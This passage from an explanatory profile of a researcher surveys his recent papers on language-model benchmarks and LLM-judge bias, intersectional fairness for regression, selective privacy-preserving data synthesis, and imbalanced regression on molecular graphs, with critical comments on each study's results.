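Moniz made these comments for university announcements, where people are naturally enthusiastic about their lab's work, but they show a consistent interest in practical research on AI that people are already using or developing. None of the comments addresses the long-term risks of much more capable AI, so they don't show what he thinks about those risks.

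The research he chose to join probably shows his priorities better than the announcements do. Four of his six projects with the lab were about explaining, auditing or correcting AI systems, or keeping people in control of them.

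## What does he research now, and with whom?

Moniz still works on rare cases, now often in chemistry. He also works on data privacy, which he took up in Porto, and on fairness and the evaluation of language models, which he added at Notre Dame.

Students and colleagues lead most of this research. For 2022 to September 2025, dblp lists Moniz as first author only on edited proceedings and a workshop preface, which fits his role as a mentor. His most frequent co-author in that period is Nitesh Chawla. On 30 June 2026, Notre Dame announced Ahmed Abbasi's appointment as director of the Lucy Family Institute, so Chawla no longer seems to hold that post.

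### Testing language models

Several of Moniz's papers on language models have co-authors from IBM. One of them, LabSafety Bench, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026. Yujun Zhou was the first author, and the senior author was Xiangliang Zhang, a computer scientist at Notre Dame.

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether language models know enough about laboratory safety for researchers to rely on their advice. In a survey of graduate students at Notre Dame, more than 10% already used language models regularly for experimental design.

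The benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions, 133 of them with images, and 404 realistic lab scenarios. For each scenario, a model must list the hazards and predict the consequences of particular actions. Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. These models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

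GPT-4o did best on the text-only questions, with 86.55%. Listing hazards was harder, and the top score was 67.85%, by the smaller GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini came first because it wrote longer lists, which gave it more chances to match the hazards in the answer key. When Zhou and colleagues made every model list exactly 3, 5 or 10 hazards, GPT-4o did better. The finding that no model passed 70% therefore depends partly on how much the models wrote. A longer list isn't necessarily safer in practice, because a researcher with 30 warnings to read may skip the one that matters.

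Zhou and colleagues also tried to improve the models. Fine-tuning, or extra training on the subject, helped the smaller ones substantially. But retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model relevant documents to consult, often made the model worse. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, highlights this result, which is not in the abstract. The result matters because retrieval is a common way to make models more reliable.

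*LabShield* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a benchmark for AI agents that operate laboratories themselves, where a planning error could do irreversible damage.

Zhang was also the senior author of *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), a study of "LLM judges" presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. *Justice or Prejudice?* tested six such judges for 12 kinds of bias. Jiayi Ye, Yanbo Wang and Yue Huang were joint first authors.

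In most of the tests, the judge picks the better of two answers. The researchers then change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the answers, and ask again. They also repeat the question with nothing changed, because a model's verdicts vary somewhat from one run to the next. This table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same:

| Judge | Nothing changed | Order swapped | Fake citation added | Told that most people prefer one answer |
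|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6 | 56.6 | 66.2 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6 | 81.8 | 84.6 | 63.8 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4 | 78.1 | 79.6 | 69.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5 | 83.2 | 86.5 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2 | 90.4 | 76.0 | 77.9 | 71.0 |

GPT-4-Turbo kept 84.6% of its verdicts when an answer gained a fake citation, and 85.6% when nothing changed. The comparison is rough because the citation test used fewer questions, but fake citations seem to have had almost no effect on this model. ChatGPT did much worse, keeping 56.6% of its verdicts when the order of the answers changed, not far above the 50% that random choices would give.

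Claude 3.5 was generally the most resistant to bias, but it was the most affected by a claim about majority opinion. Five of the six models also scored their own answers higher than other models scored them. The gap was largest for Qwen2, which gave its own answers an average of 7.64, compared with 6.58 from the others. Ye and colleagues therefore advised against using the same model to write and judge answers.

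Some of the 12 "biases" are debatable. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote correct answers in an emotional tone, and the judges tended to mark them down. A human teacher might well mark down an emotional maths solution too, and it would be odd to call that prejudice. The order of the answers is a much clearer case of bias, because nobody could defend it as a reason to prefer one.

These models are out of date too, but researchers are still working on the problem. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), by Luca Stradiotti, Jesse Davis and others, covers ways to reduce bias in LLM judges.

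Moniz had a more central role in BenchmarkCards, his project with Michael Hind and Elizabeth Daly of IBM. Anna Sokol of Notre Dame was the first author. There are now so many benchmarks that it is hard to choose one, and their names can mislead. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard form that states what a benchmark measures, where its data come from, how to interpret the score and what its limitations are.

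Sokol and colleagues use two well-known benchmarks for social harms as examples. A social media company that wants to reduce abusive text needs RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often a model produces toxic language. A researcher studying whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions needs BBQ. They also mapped more than 130 benchmarks to lists of AI risks and found that many dealt with bias but few with effects on jobs.

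To test the form, they had GPT-4o-mini draft cards for 100 benchmarks from the published papers, then asked the benchmarks' creators to check them. Of the 25 who replied, 10 said the card was correct or needed only minor changes. Sokol and colleagues took the replies as largely confirming the cards' accuracy, which seems generous because the other 15 presumably wanted more substantial corrections. The standard form has stronger support than the automatic drafts. In interviews, ten benchmark users liked the format, and their most common request was for a sample question and answer.

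Moniz's other IBM projects focused more on building better models than on testing them. According to the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab, he and Fanny Ye, a Notre Dame computer scientist, worked with IBM's Keerthiram Murugesan on reducing false statements by tying a model's answers to a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them. A related 2025 paper, with Zheyuan Zhang as first author, introduced a benchmark of nutrition and health questions. Moniz and Chawla also worked with IBM researchers on models with a separate memory, which might need less computing power and energy.

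### Fairness

Joe Germino, of the Lucy Family Institute, led Moniz's main papers on fairness. In *Intersectional Divergence* (2025), Germino, Moniz and Chawla proposed a way to measure whether a model that predicts numbers, such as incomes or risk scores, is equally accurate for different groups of people. Most fairness research deals with models that predict categories, such as whether an applicant gets a loan.

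Researchers usually check models for bias one attribute at a time, which can hide large gaps within groups. Germino and colleagues trained a model to predict incomes in a US survey. Its average error was 26.8% higher for people who were neither Black nor Hispanic than for those who were. Among men, this gap was 48.6%, but among women, the error was 3.3% higher for those who were Black or Hispanic. On COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for criminal defendants, the gap by race was 1.0% overall but 13.9% among women, with larger errors for white women.

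An average error can also hide unfairness, because it ignores which predictions matter. Suppose a bank scores clients for risk and mostly needs to identify the risky ones. Here are a model's errors for two clients from each of two groups:

| Group | Error on ordinary client | Error on high-risk client | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 6 |

The averages are the same, but the model is much worse for group B on the clients the bank cares about.

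Intersectional Divergence (ID) deals with both problems. It compares every combination of attributes, such as Black women or white men, and uses the relevance function from Moniz's work in Porto to give more weight to important values:

ID = ∫₀¹ [highest MSEₜ − lowest MSEₜ] dt

MSEₜ is a group's mean squared error over the people whose true value has a relevance of at least t. The formula takes the difference between the highest and lowest group errors at each t, then adds up these differences. This is similar to calculating SERA for each group separately, but with averages instead of sums. An ID of 0 means all groups have the same error at every level of relevance.

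In the bank example, let the ordinary clients have a relevance of 0 and the high-risk ones a relevance of 1. At t = 0, both groups have a mean squared error of 52, so there is no gap. At any higher t only the high-risk clients count, and the gap is 100 − 4 = 96. The ID is therefore 96.

This happened in the income data, where the model never predicted an income above $150,000 for Black or Hispanic men, or for women who were neither Black nor Hispanic, although some people in both groups earned that much.

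However, ID squares the errors, so it treats a risk score that is 10 points too high the same as one that is 10 points too low. That difference could decide whether a defendant goes to prison, so a court would also need to look at the direction of the errors.

Germino and colleagues also used the idea to train models. A model could lower its ID by getting worse at predicting the best-served group, which would help nobody. Their training method avoids this by reducing errors for all the other groups. They combined it with training on SERA and compared 13 methods over 80 trials on four datasets. The combined method had the best average rank on ID (3.34, against 4.59 for a standard model). This gain in fairness came with lower typical accuracy, as the method's rank on ordinary squared error was 6.76, against 1.57 for the standard model.

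The number of groups is another practical limit, because it doubles with each yes-or-no attribute. The income dataset has 2,341 people, and with two attributes the smallest group has 453. Six attributes would make 64 groups averaging about 37 people each. Few of those people would have high incomes, so a couple of bad predictions could decide the result.

The same three researchers published FairMOE in 2024. It is a "mixture of experts", a system that combines several models, and is designed for counterfactual fairness, meaning that a prediction should stay the same if the person's race or sex were different. It also offers different levels of interpretability for users who need to understand how it reached a prediction.

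### Privacy

Moniz's main collaborators on privacy research are Tânia Carvalho and Luís Antunes, both of the University of Porto. In 2021, before he left Porto, he and Carvalho published their first paper on how much protecting privacy reduces predictive performance.

Removing names from a dataset doesn't make it anonymous, because a combination such as date of birth, gender and profession may identify one person. Organisations can blur the data or replace all of it with synthetic data, but both methods also alter the records of people who were never at much risk of being identified, which makes the data less useful.

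Carvalho, Moniz and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially-Private Data Synthetisation for Efficient Re-Identification Risk Control*, proposed replacing only the riskiest records. Their method borrows from SMOTE, the technique for creating synthetic rare cases:

1. Choose the attributes that an intruder might know, and find the records whose combination of those attributes occurs no more than twice.
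2. For each of these records, find similar records in the dataset.
3. Create a replacement by moving each number some way towards or away from the value in a similar record. A random draw decides how far. For a category such as profession, pick one at random from the similar records.
4. Keep the value that a model will later have to predict.

Suppose the original record is for a 40-year-old and the similar record is for a 50-year-old. A draw of 0.3 makes the new age 43, and a draw of −0.2 makes it 38. If the two ages are equal, the method uses the spread of ages in the data instead, so the new value still differs from the old one.

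The draws come from a Laplace distribution, a standard source of noise in differential privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one person's record. A parameter, ε, sets the limit, and a lower ε means more noise and more privacy. Carvalho and colleagues used an ε of 5 because more noise would have disturbed their data too much. The average shift is then a fifth of the distance between the two records, or two years in the example.

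This is fairly weak protection by the usual definition, because at ε = 5 one person's record can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e⁵, or about 148. The method also leaves the lower-risk records unchanged, so any formal guarantee can cover only the records it replaces, and the dataset as a whole isn't differentially private in the usual sense. The title overstates what the method does, although replacing the riskiest records may still be sensible.

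On 17 datasets, models trained on the new data predicted better than those trained on data from deep-learning generators or other differentially private methods, and the risk of someone linking a record to a person was comparable. In the journal version, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) reported that the method was at least nine times faster and needed no specialised hardware, which could matter a good deal to a hospital or a town council.

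The tests were somewhat artificial, however, because Carvalho and colleagues chose at random which attributes the intruder knew. A real intruder is much more likely to know someone's age than a random column of a medical file.

Privacy can also conflict with fairness. In *A Three-Way Knot* (2023), Carvalho, Moniz and Antunes examined how privacy, fairness and predictive performance affect one another. They presented it at a conference on Faial, Moniz's home island, and he co-edited the proceedings.

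These two goals could conflict, because research on imbalanced learning tries to make models give more weight to the rare records that a privacy method has to obscure. Suppose a hospital has data on 1,000 patients, only two of whom are women over 90. A method that replaces rare combinations of attributes will change those two records and leave most of the others alone. A model trained on the new data may be just as accurate overall but worse for very old women, for whom there was already the least data. Weaker privacy would improve predictions for these women but make them easier to identify.

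### Rare cases in chemistry

Moniz's recent work on rare cases often uses graphs, which are sets of points with links between them. A molecule, for example, is a graph with atoms as points and bonds as links. Yihong Ma led a survey of imbalanced classification on graphs with Yijun Tian, Moniz and Chawla, and *ACM Computing Surveys* published it in 2025. Ma also led a 2024 paper that treated predicting chemical reaction yields as an imbalanced regression problem.

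Drug discovery has the same difficulty as predicting popular news, because very potent compounds are the most interesting but make up a tiny fraction of the total. The usual remedy, creating a synthetic example between two real ones, doesn't work directly because there is no obvious halfway point between two molecules.

Nogueira, Gomes and colleagues (2025) proposed a way around this in *Spectral Manifold Harmonization for Graph Imbalanced Regression*. Brenda Nogueira, the first author, had already worked with Moniz on fisheries in the Azores. Her co-authors include Gabe Gomes of Carnegie Mellon University and Meng Jiang of Notre Dame.

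Their method, SMH, first converts each molecule's graph into a list of numbers that describes its overall structure, using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links. It then learns how these numbers vary with the property of interest, such as solubility. Next it chooses values of the property for which to create new examples, giving each value y a weight of:

w(y) = φ(y) / (p(y) + ε)

Here φ is the relevance function, p(y) is the density, which measures how common the value y is, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero (unrelated to the ε in differential privacy). A value with a relevance of 1 and a density of 0.01 gets a weight of about 100. One with a relevance of 0.5 and a density of 0.1 gets about 5, so the method is one-twentieth as likely to choose it. SMH then generates a new list of numbers for each chosen value and converts it back into a graph.

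Nogueira and colleagues tested SMH on three public datasets, with low values as the relevant ones. They compared it with the same prediction model without synthetic data, with a version that used Paula Branco's SMOGN, and with HiMol, a model pre-trained on molecules. These are the SERA scores, where lower is better:

| Dataset | Compounds | No synthetic data | SMH | SMOGN version | HiMol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
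| FreeSolv (energy of dissolving in water) | 642 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| ESOL (solubility in water) | 1,128 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Lipophilicity (preference for oil over water) | 4,200 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

The abstract reports "consistent improvements" for the relevant values, but SERA improved on only two of the three datasets. The biggest gain, on FreeSolv, is the least certain because the baseline's score varied so much between rounds of testing (0.83 ± 0.9) that the difference could be due to chance. The average error there also rose from 1.07 to 1.25. HiMol matched SMH on lipophilicity and had a lower average error on all three datasets, so a chemist who wants one general model might prefer it.

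It is also unclear whether the synthetic molecules could exist. Nogueira and colleagues checked that they had about as many atoms and bonds as the real ones, but a graph can have realistic numbers of both and still break the rules of chemistry. That may not matter if the synthetic data only serve to train a better model, but it would matter a lot if someone used the method to propose new drugs.
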